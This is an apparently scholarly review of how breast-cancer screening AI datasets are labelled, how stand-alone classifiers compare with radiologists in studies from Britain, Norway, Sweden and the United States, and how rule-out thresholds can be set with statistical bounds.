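The labels in the RSNA collection can hide missed cancers completely. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) sorted the collection's images by BI-RADS category. All 664 cancer images that have a category are in BI-RADS 0, and none of the 18,037 images in categories 1 and 2 is labelled as cancer. This does not mean that the radiologists caught every cancer. As Shafie and colleagues explain, the collection counts a cancer only if an abnormal screen led to a biopsy or operation that confirmed it, so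 a missed cancer cannot be labelled positive.

Pedemonte and colleagues addressed this problem by sorting outcomes into seven classes. The counts below are for Washington University in St. Louis, the larger of their two American data sources.

| Class | What happened | Examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | BI-RADS 1 | 91,413 |
| Screening benign | BI-RADS 2 | 11,121 |
| Diagnostic benign | BI-RADS 0, then cleared by further imaging | 12,208 |
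| Pathology benign | Biopsy found a benign lesion | 1,638 |
| High-risk | Biopsy found high-risk tissue that did not prove to be cancer | 407 |
| Malignant | Biopsy found cancer | 979 |
| Interval cancer | BI-RADS 1 or 2, then cancer before the next screen | 78 |

Developers can build all three kinds of label from these classes. "Malignant" alone gives a biopsy label. Adding interval cancers gives a follow-up label, which Pedemonte and colleagues used to evaluate their rule-out software. Grouping the four classes from "diagnostic benign" to "malignant" roughly reproduces the recall decision. The classes also distinguish healthy women whose mammograms raised no concern from healthy women who had further tests, two groups that a yes-or-no cancer label would merge.

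A breast entered one of the first three classes only if the woman had another examination at least two years later and no biopsy anywhere in her records. Otherwise it counted as "unknown". Each examination took the more serious class of its two breasts, with "unknown" ranking above those three classes and below "pathology benign". An examination with one normal breast and one unknown breast was therefore excluded from the dataset, while an examination with one unknown breast and one cancer was kept and labelled as cancer.

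This makes the negative labels much more reliable, but it also removes women who moved away, stopped attending or had an earlier benign biopsy from the data. The remaining negatives may be easier to classify than those in a clinic.

The rule also does not recover every missed cancer. Interval cancers make up 7% of the cancers from Washington University, compared with 25% in the cohort. The team counted interval cancers for only 12 months in the American data, compared with 36 months in the British data, which explains part of the gap. Cancers diagnosed at other hospitals may explain some of the rest.

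### Rules that leave out BI-RADS 0

BI-RADS 0 is awkward as a label because it records an unfinished assessment. *Visualizing the Invisible* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes MammoColor, a system that colours mammograms to make suspicious areas stand out. Its developers counted BI-RADS 1 to 3 as negative and 4 to 6 as positive, and excluded 0 so that every case would have a definite answer.

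MammoColor is presented as a tool for screening triage, but at screening, BI-RADS 0 means recall. If American radiologists had read the cohort, nearly all of the 358 recalled women would have a 0 and be excluded. The other 9,642 women, including the 20 with missed cancers, would remain as negatives, leaving almost no positives.

The rule worked for MammoColor because the radiologists who labelled its training collection, VinDr-Mammo, gave every examination a final category and never used BI-RADS 0. A positive label there means the images looked suspicious enough to justify a biopsy, not that a biopsy found cancer.

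Ye and colleagues asked six radiologists to read 100 cases with and without the colours. Specificity was 0.90 without the colours and 0.96 with them (p = 0.052), and Ye and colleagues suggest that the colours could reduce false-positive recalls. But the reference was the BI-RADS category in the clinical report, so a radiologist who correctly disagreed with the report would have been counted as wrong. The higher specificity therefore shows somewhat closer agreement with the report about which cases were not suspicious.

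Kundu and colleagues also excluded BI-RADS 0 when they trained a model on EMBED, but they kept the images from follow-up appointments, so recalled women could still be included under their final category. This is a better solution, although it mixes screening and diagnostic images, and a network may learn to tell them apart.

Of the 7,346 positive images, 6,263 (85%) were BI-RADS 4, a category in which the chance of cancer ranges from 2% to 95%. The model's positive predictive value of 0.896 means that about nine in ten flagged images had a category of 4 or higher, but the share with cancer could be far lower.

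BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign", does not clearly belong to either the positive or the negative class. Ye and colleagues count it as negative, while Kundu and colleagues leave it out of both classes. VinDr-Mammo has 930 images in category 3 and 988 in categories 4 and 5 together, so counting category 3 as positive would nearly double the positives. Category 3 carries a cancer risk under 2%, so it belongs with the negatives if the model is meant to find cancer. But because women in this category have a short-interval follow-up, it belongs with the positives if the model is meant to identify women who need something other than routine screening.

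The definition of a positive can differ even within one study. *Ensemble of radiomics and ConvNeXt for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) uses two collections, TecSalud, where the 369 positives are mammograms graded BI-RADS 4 or 5, and RSNA, where the positives are cancers. If a model does better on one collection, the images may be easier to classify, or the difference may come from how positives are defined. Published counts for RSNA also differ. This study lists 248 positives among 11,913 mammograms, while Shafie and colleagues count 486 among 11,913 examinations.

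### Which examinations, breasts and images count as positive

Kendall and colleagues describe the 149 positive cases in their Newfoundland collection as biopsy-confirmed cancers. In later papers from the same university, Shafie and colleagues call the cases "cancer-positive", but Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues refer to the prevalence of "recall-suspicious findings" and describe the labelling scheme as "normal–suspicious".

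Under the second description, a positive would be any examination that a radiologist found suspicious. The collection's 1,516 false alarms would then make up 91% of the positives. When the label is cancer, these false alarms are negatives, and they are the hardest negatives in the collection because they have already misled a radiologist. Leaving them out makes a model's task much easier.

The 149 cancer cases contain 652 images, but cancer usually affects only one breast, so Shafie and colleagues labelled 337 images as positive and the other 315 as negative. If they had given every image its examination's label, the network would have learned from 315 cancer-free images labelled as positive.

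Labelling by breast removes that error but leaves a smaller one. In RSNA, and in Ye and colleagues' work, both views of a breast share one label. If a tumour shows only in the view from the side, the view from above is still labelled positive, even though the tumour isn't visible in it. A network that scores the whole breast can avoid this error because it needs to find the tumour in only one of the two images.

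Wu and colleagues asked radiologists to mark the biopsied lesions on the mammograms, using the pathology reports. In 32.8% of the examinations, the radiologists could not mark the lesion because it had been detected on ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging and was not visible in either mammographic view, even in hindsight.

Developers disagree about how to handle lesions that appear only on ultrasound. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025) describes a Thai model whose labels came from reports that gave a single final BI-RADS category for mammography and ultrasound combined. Its developers excluded ultrasound-only lesions so that the network would learn from positives visible on mammograms, but a test set filtered in the same way would overstate the share of all cancers the model can find.

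Park and colleagues kept cancers that radiologists had not seen on the images when they trained the current NYU system, so that the network could learn from the pathology results. They stored the BI-RADS category separately from the malignant and benign labels.

### What BI-RADS labels are good for

One advantage of recall labels is that every examination has one as soon as the radiologist finishes the report, so developers need not wait years for follow-up. The cohort also has 358 positive recall labels, six times the number of positive biopsy labels. Recall labels also carry information about benign findings. They separate a woman with an obvious cyst (BI-RADS 2) from a woman with no findings (BI-RADS 1), while a biopsy label puts both in the same class. Wu and colleagues' two-stage training is the best evidence that this information helps, even when the final aim is to find cancer.

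For some purposes, the radiologist's decision is the right thing to predict. A programme planning its assessment clinics needs to know how many women its readers will recall, because the 298 healthy women need appointments just as the 60 with cancer do. The perfect cancer detector would be close to useless here, since its AUC for predicting recall is 0.58. However, a model trained on one group of readers could be wrong about how many women another group will recall, because recall decisions depend on the reader. Ding and colleagues cite American data in which only 59% of radiologists met the recommended rate of abnormal readings.

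Chegini and Mahloojifar (2025), in *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information*, give a different reason for predicting the BI-RADS category: a radiologist can only estimate from a mammogram how likely a lesion is to be malignant, and BI-RADS is the scale for reporting that estimate. They trained a network on biopsy results and converted its uncertainty into a category. Near-certainty that a mass was benign became BI-RADS 2, slightly less certainty became BI-RADS 3, and so on.

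They then compared the network with the radiologists' original categories by F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Pathology was the reference. For masses in BI-RADS 3, the network scored 60% and the radiologists 48%. The radiologists' figure may be an artefact, because every mass in a category gets the same classification. If the score is an average over the benign and malignant classes, as seems likely from the numbers, giving every mass the same classification cannot score above 50%.

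MammoSeek uses both kinds of label and keeps them apart. A language model examines the mammogram, zooms in on suspicious areas and writes a description of each breast with a BI-RADS category. Its instructions allow only the screening categories 0, 1 and 2. A separate formula, a logistic regression, then determines recall:

log odds of cancer = b₀ + b₁ × breast score + b₂ × detector score + b₃ × lesion score + b₄ × BI-RADS category

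The first three inputs come from image networks, and the fourth is the category. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights (the b values) on 1,812 examinations with labels linked to pathology, and set the threshold at 90% specificity. The category's weight therefore depends on how well it predicted cancer in those examinations.

Removing the language model hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.824 to 0.811 on EMBED and from 0.818 to 0.828 on VinDr-Mammo. The effect was larger at the chosen threshold, where removing it lowered sensitivity on VinDr-Mammo from 51% to 28% and raised specificity from 89% to 97%. But the reference labels in VinDr-Mammo are BI-RADS categories, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from the language model may come from agreeing with radiologists. Settling this would take a second collection with biopsy results.

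### What a label specification should state

A label specification should be exact enough for another team to rebuild the same labels from the same records. It needs to give:

- the unit that carries the label (image, breast or examination), and the rule for passing a label from one unit to another;
- the event that makes a case positive, including whether DCIS and high-risk tissue count;
- the period within which that event must happen;
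- the evidence behind a negative label, such as a later clear screen or a check against a cancer registry;
- the number of cases left out and the reason for each exclusion, including BI-RADS 0, 3 and 6, unknown outcomes and lesions that the mammogram does not show;
- for labels based on readers, how many people read each examination, what else they could see and how they settled disagreements.

For a programme that screens every two years, a follow-up label might read: "An examination is positive if pathology confirms invasive cancer or DCIS in either breast within 24 months and before the next screen. It is negative if the woman has a clear screen at least 24 months later. We exclude all other examinations and list them by reason." A recall label for the same programme might read: "An examination is positive if the consensus conference recalled the woman because of a suspicious finding."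 If developers train a model on labels from one rule and test it on labels from another, they should publish both rules.

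## How accurate classifiers are without a human reader

A good classifier used alone finds about as many cancers as a single radiologist, usually with some extra false alarms. Results are mixed when classifiers are compared with the decisions that double-reading programmes reach after arbitration, and the largest study found that the software missed more cancers at a similar recall rate. Accuracy also varies so much between products and places that results from one programme poorly predict results in another.

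### Which human decision to compare with

Double reading produces verdicts from a first and a second reader, then a final decision. The final decision is usually the hardest for a classifier to outperform, because arbitration removes many false alarms. In the five NHS services that tested Google's software, first readers wanted to recall 5.5% of women, but the services recalled 4.0%.

The second reader is hard to use as a benchmark when they can see the first reader's decision, as they could in four of those five services. Researchers therefore often compare software with the first reader. In the United States, a single radiologist reads the mammogram and makes the final decision.

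### The claims of 2020 and the doubts that followed

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (January 2020), McKinney and colleagues tested a Google system on a representative British dataset and an enriched American one, and described it as "capable of surpassing human experts". Compared with human readers, the system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 in the British, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points (HealthDay, 2020). AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020) reports that the British data came from almost 26,000 women and that the researchers' employers included Google Health and its sister company DeepMind.

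In 2020, Schaffter, Buist and colleagues published the results of the DREAM challenge, an open competition for mammography algorithms, in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. The AUC was 0.858 on 144,231 American examinations and 0.903 on a Swedish dataset. In 2021, Freeman and colleagues reviewed the field in the *BMJ* and judged the evidence weak.

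One reason for caution was how researchers had measured radiologists' performance. In a reader study, radiologists assess a set of test cases, often with many added cancers, and their answers don't affect patient care. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which software had a pooled AUC of 0.87 in such studies, against 0.81 for radiologists. Software and radiologists performed similarly when the review used the decisions radiologists had made in real screening.

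### The NHS study of Google's system

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested a later version of Google's system on a much larger British sample. Some of them worked for Google Research, and others for NHS trusts and universities.

The team drew 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five screening services, mostly screened in 2015 and 2016, and analysed 115,973 of them. A woman counted as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of her mammogram, which covers the three years to her next screen plus some time for late appointments. By that rule, 2,001 women had cancer.

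| Measure | Software alone | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Women with cancer flagged, per 1,000 screened | 9.33 | 7.54 |

For every 1,000 women, the software flagged about two more with cancer and nine more without it than the first reader did. About one in seven of the women it flagged had cancer, much the same as for the first reader. At women's first screens, however, the software flagged fewer women than the first reader did.

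The software was also more sensitive than the second reader and the final decision. For invasive cancers alone, its sensitivity was 54%, against 43% for the first reader and 46% for both the second reader and the final decision. But the final decision led to the recall of only 4.0% of women, so using the software as the sole reader would have meant recalling 25 more women per 1,000. In a programme the size of England's, that is about 54,000 more women a year.

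The balance between missed cancers and false alarms depends partly on the threshold the team chose. They used earlier data to set a threshold for each screening service, favouring sensitivity over specificity. A later analysis suggested that, with a higher threshold, the classifier could match the readers' specificity and still detect cancers at a competitive rate.

The team replaced most women in the sample who had no later screen with similar women who did, because it could not confirm that women without a later screen were free of cancer. It also added interval cancers where local records contained fewer than the national figures implied. These steps make the reference standard more reliable but under-represent women who attend irregularly. The team also simulated the software as a second reader and ran it silently at 12 London sites, where it had to change the threshold.

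### Why the same system has a sensitivity of 54% and 91%

The sensitivity of 54% is lower than the figures in other studies mostly because of the reference standard. When Kelly and colleagues counted only screen-detected cancers, the same software at the same thresholds had a sensitivity of 91.3%. The numbers flagged below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Type of cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the software | Share |
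|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| Interval | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| Found at the next screen | 789 | about 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

The 91.3% is the share of cancers found by the NHS that the software would have flagged. The NHS would score 100% on this measure, so the software could never score higher. The 54.1% covers every cancer that surfaced within 39 months of the mammogram, and no reader could reach 100% on that measure because some of those tumours were invisible or did not yet exist on the day of the mammogram.

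The usual definition of programme sensitivity lies between the two, because it counts screen-detected and interval cancers but not those found at the next screen. By that definition, the software flagged about 884 of 1,212 cancers (73%) and the NHS found 876 (72%).

Specificity hardly changes, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. Under the narrow standard, the 282 later cancers that the software flagged count as false alarms, but among about 115,000 women they lower its specificity only from 94.3% to 94.1%.

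Whether the software or the human reader looks better can depend on which cancers the reference standard includes. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) used 194,145 British examinations with 1,718 screen-detected and 293 interval cancers. The first reader flagged 90.8% of the screen-detected cancers and the software 85.9%. For interval cancers, the software flagged 31.7% and the first reader 7.2%. When both types are combined, the first reader's lead narrows to 78.6% against 78.0%.

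That dataset has about one interval cancer for every six screen-detected ones, whereas the ratio in the NHS guidance is one to three. At the NHS ratio, if detection rates for each type of cancer stayed the same, the software would detect 72% of all cancers and the human readers 70%. Any study that fails to record some interval cancers therefore favours the human readers.

### What a five-point margin allows

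Kelly and colleagues describe the software's specificity as non-inferior to the first reader's. A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. Here the margin was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

Of every 1,000 women in the study, 983 had no cancer, so a drop of five percentage points in specificity would mean 49 extra false alarms per 1,000 women screened. The first reader raised about 47, so the software could have raised about twice as many and still been close to passing. A drop of five percentage points in sensitivity would mean missing only 100 more of the 2,001 cancers, or 0.9 per 1,000 women screened.

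The difference in specificity was 0.9 points, well within the five-point margin. The margin matters more in the comparison with the final decision, where the software was also non-inferior despite 25 extra recalls per 1,000 women. Kelly and colleagues defend the margin as strict by the standards of earlier breast screening research, but they also warn that specificity can hide differences that matter to patients. The number of extra recalls per 1,000 women is more informative for a programme than a finding of non-inferiority.

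### Other products, other programmes

The largest single test comes from Norway, which screens women every two years with independent double reading. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested Vara, a commercial product, on 1,017,208 examinations. The researchers worked for hospitals, universities and the cancer registry that runs the programme. As in Britain, measured accuracy depended heavily on the reference standard. The AUC was 0.974 for screen-detected cancers alone and about 0.92 with interval cancers included.

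The programme's readers recalled 3.2% of women and found 76.7% of all screen-detected and interval cancers. The 3% of examinations scored highest by the Vara software contained 67.0% of those cancers. At nearly the same recall rate, the software alone would have missed about ten more cancers in every hundred. It would have had to flag far more women to find more cancers than the readers did. The top 10% of scores contained 80.1% of the cancers. The comparison somewhat favours the readers, because a cancer that Vara flagged but readers found only at the next screen counts as a false alarm.

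*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same Swedish examinations, which none of the developers had used for training. Two models were designed to detect existing cancer and two to predict future cancer in women with a clear screen. The researchers set each model's threshold to match the 70.7% sensitivity of double reading, then compared the models' false alarms. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, gave the study no financial support.

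| Model | Designed for | AUC | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara Detection | Detection | 0.92 | 97.1% | 29 |
| RSNA Detection (competition winner) | Detection | 0.90 | 94.2% | 58 |
| Transpara Risk | Prediction | 0.92 | 94.0% | 60 |
| Mirai | Prediction | 0.88 | 87.8% | 122 |

The two Transpara models had the same AUC, but at the chosen sensitivity one produced twice as many false positives as the other. Transpara Detection's specificity is close to what a European programme achieves after arbitration, which makes this the most favourable result for software alone. But the dataset is enriched, with cancer in 3.7% of examinations, and all the healthy women in it had a negative result at their latest screen, so some may have been easy to classify. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines.

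Transpara Detection had the same sensitivity as the readers but found some different cancers. It missed 54 of the 524 cancers that the readers had found and flagged 54 of the 217 that they had missed.

The competition winner in the table came from a 2023 contest that drew more than 1,500 teams, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) reports that 1,537 algorithms were tested on a set in which 2% of breasts had cancer. The median algorithm correctly flagged 0.54% of breasts, or about a quarter of the cancers, and the top-ranked one correctly flagged 1%, or about half. Their recall rates were low, at 1.7% and 1.5%, so higher thresholds explain part of why they missed so many cancers.

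An American study gave a less favourable result for software. Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied a commercial product to 26,693 ordinary mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations from 2010 to 2019. They used a state registry to find cancers diagnosed within a year. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives these figures for the ordinary mammograms:

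| | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| Software, "elevated risk" only | 74.4% | 14.0% | 99.8% |
| Software, "intermediate" and "elevated" | 94.0% | 41.8% | Not given |

At the stricter threshold, the software found fewer cancers than the radiologists and recalled almost twice as many women. At the looser threshold, it found more cancers than the radiologists but would have recalled four in ten women.

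Negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who have no cancer, is a weak measure of accuracy when cancer is rare. It is very high in both rows that include it, but the study's figures imply that about six women in 1,000 had cancer, so a programme that cleared everyone without looking would reach 99.4%. A value of 99.9% means roughly one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared women, and 99.8% means roughly two. The one-year follow-up also favours the radiologists, because a recall leads to a prompt diagnosis, while a cancer that only the software flagged may take longer to be diagnosed.

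### What the systematic reviews found

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of software working alone, covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915). The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, was wider, from 0.731 to 0.960. The accuracy a programme gets from a classifier it buys could therefore range from mediocre to outstanding.

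Later studies did not report higher accuracy than earlier ones, and enriched datasets did not give higher AUCs than ordinary screening populations. European studies had the highest average AUC (0.928), but they differed from the others in products and reading systems, so geography may not be the cause.

Only three of the 14 studies also gave an AUC for radiologists. Software had a higher AUC than the average of 101 radiologists on an enriched dataset (0.840 against 0.814) and than the radiologists in a Korean cohort (0.800 against 0.740). In an Australian cohort, the radiologists had the higher AUC, at 0.930 against 0.830 for the software.

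Across the nine studies that reported enough detail to pool, sensitivity averaged 73.3% and specificity 92.4%. At that specificity, software would wrongly flag about 76 of every 1,000 women without breast cancer. These averages combine studies that chose their thresholds differently. Three matched a human reader's specificity, four used a preset value, and two picked the threshold that worked best on the same data they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the result.

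Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of these accuracy estimates as very low, and none of the studies they included proposes software as the sole reader. They did not search several major databases, and when they first screened the records they had retrieved, they identified only 18 of the 24 eligible studies. Later checks found the other six.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations. Five of the studies tested versions of Transpara. At a threshold of 3 on Transpara's ten-point scale, false alarms made up 72% of all examinations and missed cancers 0.02%. At a threshold of 9, false alarms fell to 11% and missed cancers rose to 0.12%.

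The second figure in each pair looks small because its denominator is everyone screened. The programme in the invented cohort misses a quarter of its cancers, yet its false negatives are only 0.2% of everyone screened. Two of the studies also counted only screen-detected cancers, so their counts exclude any cancer that both the software and the readers missed.

Only one of the seven studies checked whether the software had marked the right place, and only one reported whether the software had failed to process any images. Both matter if no person looks at the mammogram. If the software correctly flags a mammogram but marks the wrong place, the follow-up search may find nothing. A person also still has to read any image the software cannot process.

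Another meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), pooled 13 studies of software working alongside readers. Cancer detection and recall were almost the same as with double reading, but these results are for the whole workflow, so they don't show how accurate the software would be alone.

### Alarms that nobody investigated

Almost all of these studies ran software on old mammograms, so they are open to verification bias. When the software flags a woman whom the readers had cleared, researchers have no assessment or biopsy to check the result against and can only look at whether she was later diagnosed with cancer.

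Retrospective studies use later diagnoses to judge the software's alarms for women who were not recalled. If a woman later developed cancer, the study counts the alarm as correct, even though the tumour may not have been there at the time of screening, or the assessment clinic might have found nothing and sent her home. If she did not develop cancer during follow-up, the study counts the alarm as false, although a biopsy might have found a slow-growing tumour or DCIS. The first error overstates the software's accuracy and the second understates it, and researchers cannot tell from old records which is larger.

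Retrospective studies that ignore later cancers can underestimate how many cancers software detects. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), a British study of more than 306,000 examinations, modelled small falls in cancer detection when software was used. It attributes them partly to its retrospective design, which gave software no credit for finding cancer in women whom readers had never recalled.

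High algorithm scores on mammograms that readers have cleared are associated with later cancer. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (2026) tested four algorithms, including Google's and Transpara's, on 112,621 mammograms that NHS readers had passed as negative. For the best algorithms, the top 4% of scores contained about 20% of the cancers that appeared over the next five years, five times what chance would give. A high score therefore indicates raised risk, but the woman may not have a tumour that a clinic could find.

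Location marks partly test whether the software's flags would have led to earlier diagnoses. When Google's software flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases but the exact site of the tumour in only 58%. For cancers found at the next screen, it marked the exact site in 53%. If only the precisely marked cancers would have been diagnosed earlier, and the same shares held in all five services, the software's detection rate would fall from 9.3 to about 8.2 per 1,000. That is still above the first reader's 7.5, but the software's advantage would shrink by more than half.

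A small tomosynthesis study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), found a similar problem. The software correctly located 16 of 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong place in another 11. As in the NHS reviews, many interval cancers show little or no sign on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and saw no abnormality on 69% of the earlier mammograms, even in hindsight.

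Long follow-up can identify alarms that were probably false. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two models had both placed in their top 5% for risk. Both human readers had cleared these mammograms, and the women remained free of cancer for up to six years. Around 70% of the AI marks pointed to calcifications with no other finding. One of the models came from the Norwegian Computing Center, with which at least one of the paper's authors is affiliated.

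Two radiologists then reviewed the images. They judged 93% to be clearly negative when they could compare them with earlier mammograms, but only 58% when they could not. The models had no earlier images, which may explain some of their false alarms. However, the reviewers were probably more willing to dismiss a mark because they knew that none of the women had developed cancer.

A prospective study can investigate cases as the software flags them. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish trial in Ciurescu and colleagues' review, compared different ways of reading the same women's mammograms. Software alone led to 0.98 times as many cancer diagnoses as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This is the strongest evidence in the review that software can detect as many cancers as two radiologists, though it comes from one programme and one product.

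## Choosing a score below which no radiologist reads

In rule-out, examinations that score below a threshold get a normal result without a radiologist reading them. The threshold has to be very low, because raising it saves more work but misses more cancers. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), using 2,652 examinations scored from 1 to 10 by software. Ruling out examinations with scores of 1 or 2 would have cut reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers, while ruling out those with scores up to 5 would have cut it by 47% and missed 7%. A quarter of all the examinations in the study showed cancer, so the savings would differ in ordinary screening, where cancer is rarer.

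### Cancers missed and cancers lost

The share removed is the proportion of all examinations that score below the threshold. The false omission rate is the proportion of women dismissed this way who have cancer.

The cancers lost to rule-out are those that the software dismisses but a radiologist would have caught. Neither figure measures that loss, because both include cancers that radiologists would also have missed, and the women with those cancers would get a normal result with or without rule-out.

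Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They ran Mirai, the risk model from the previous section, on 114,229 mammograms from one Californian centre. Of the women screened, 864 were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had recalled 716 of them and missed 148.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
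|---|---|---|
| Examinations removed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Already missed by radiologists | 19 | 82 |
| Cancers lost | 30 | 141 |
| False recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Radiologists' missed cancers still on the reading list | 129 | 66 |

The higher threshold maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so it is a poor basis for choosing a rule-out threshold. Here, the higher threshold would miss a fifth of the cancers that the radiologists had found.

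The lower threshold comes from a different rule, that rule-out should cause no net increase in missed cancers. Radiologists reading a shorter list with a higher proportion of cancers might find some they would otherwise have overlooked. If they found 30% of the 129 such cancers still on the list, they would gain 39, more than offsetting the 30 lost to rule-out. They would break even at 23%. At the higher threshold they could not break even, because finding all 66 would still leave 75 lost.

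Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is hypothetical and the true figure unknown. If that 30% is not credited, the lower threshold misses 4% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Mirai analysed only ordinary mammograms, while the radiologists had tomosynthesis for some of the women, so the counts are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of how a current detection product would perform.

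### How many women it takes to show a low cancer rate

Suppose a programme wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissed women has cancer. It follows up n dismissed women and finds no cancer in any of them. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The programme can rule out a rate of p or higher once this chance is no more than α, the risk of error it accepts:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

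For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. With p = 0.001, the formula gives −4.6052 ÷ −0.0010005 = 4,602.9, so the programme needs to find no cancer among 4,603 dismissed women. If the software dismisses one woman in five, the test must include about 23,000 examinations. At 95% confidence, 2,995 dismissed women would be enough.

A test that large will usually turn up some cancers. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to k cancers among n women. It is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer cancers equals α:

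Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i women from n. Each cancer found raises the number of women needed to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Cancers among the dismissed | Dismissed women needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 |
| 1 | about 6,600 |
| 2 | about 8,400 |
| 5 | about 13,100 |
| 10 | about 20,100 |

In the Californian data, a Mirai threshold of 0.02 removes 11,287 examinations, which include 3 cancers. The upper bound on the cancer rate in the removed examinations is 0.9 per 1,000, so this threshold passes, but it removes only 10% of the workload. A threshold of 0.03 removes 21% of the workload, including 17 cancers. The observed rate is 0.7 per 1,000, but the upper bound is 1.2, so this threshold fails.

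The calculation is valid only if each woman counts once, because four images of one woman are not four independent tests. The programme must also choose the threshold using data outside the test set, because trying many thresholds on the test set and keeping the best will make the bound too optimistic.

One in 1,000 is a strict target if the count includes interval cancers. In the invented cohort, human readers clear 9,642 women, of whom 20 (about 2 in 1,000) have cancer. The target is much easier to meet if only screen-detected cancers are counted.

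### Training a classifier around the threshold

Developers normally train a classifier first and choose its threshold afterwards. TRUST, which Shafie and colleagues published in September 2026, brings the threshold into training. At the start of each of 20 rounds, the program scores a tenth of the data that it has set aside. It then finds the highest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson bound, here at 95% confidence, puts the share of positive images among those dismissed at no more than 1%. During the round, any cancer image that scores below the threshold or just above it adds a penalty to the training error:

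penalty = max(0, τ + 0.10 − s)

With a threshold of 0.20, a cancer image scoring 0.15 adds a penalty of 0.15, and one scoring 0.40 adds none. Training raises the scores of low-scoring cancer images, so the program recalculates the threshold before the next round.

The team froze Mammo-CLIP, trained only a final layer, and compared TRUST with ordinary training on the Newfoundland and RSNA collections. They chose the final threshold on a fifth of the cases, aiming to keep 98% of cancers above it, and tested it on the rest.

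| Trained on | Tested on | Dismissed, ordinary training | Dismissed, TRUST | 99% upper bound on cancer rate, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | Newfoundland | Missed the target | 19.7% | 0.70% |
| RSNA | RSNA | 7.0% | 14.3% | 1.06% |
| RSNA | Newfoundland | Missed the target | 13.0% | 1.06% |

Recalculating the threshold accounts for part of the gain. With the same penalty but a threshold fixed at 0.05, the model dismissed 15.5% of the Newfoundland cases and 9.9% of the RSNA cases. On RSNA, TRUST had the lowest AUC of the five training methods the team compared (0.714) but dismissed the most cases, so a method with a higher AUC was not necessarily better for ruling out cases.

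In the external test, the model's weights came from RSNA, but the team set a new threshold using a fifth of the Newfoundland cases, which contained only about 30 cancers. A new site would therefore need its own cases with known outcomes before it could use the model this way.

The bounds are all far above 1 in 1,000. The lowest, 7.0 per 1,000, is based on about 947 dismissed women and corresponds to one cancer among them. Even with no cancers, a group that small could not give a bound below 4.9 per 1,000. A rate of 7 per 1,000 is close to the cancer rate among all women in ordinary screening, so a programme could meet that bound by dismissing women at random.

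This is partly due to enrichment, since cancer is about three times as common in the Newfoundland collection as in the cohort. Rescaling would bring the bound down to roughly 2 per 1,000. The AUCs of about 0.72 are also well below those of the commercial products in the previous section. TRUST is evidence for a training method, which might also improve a stronger network, but the model itself is not ready to be used to clear women without a radiologist's reading.

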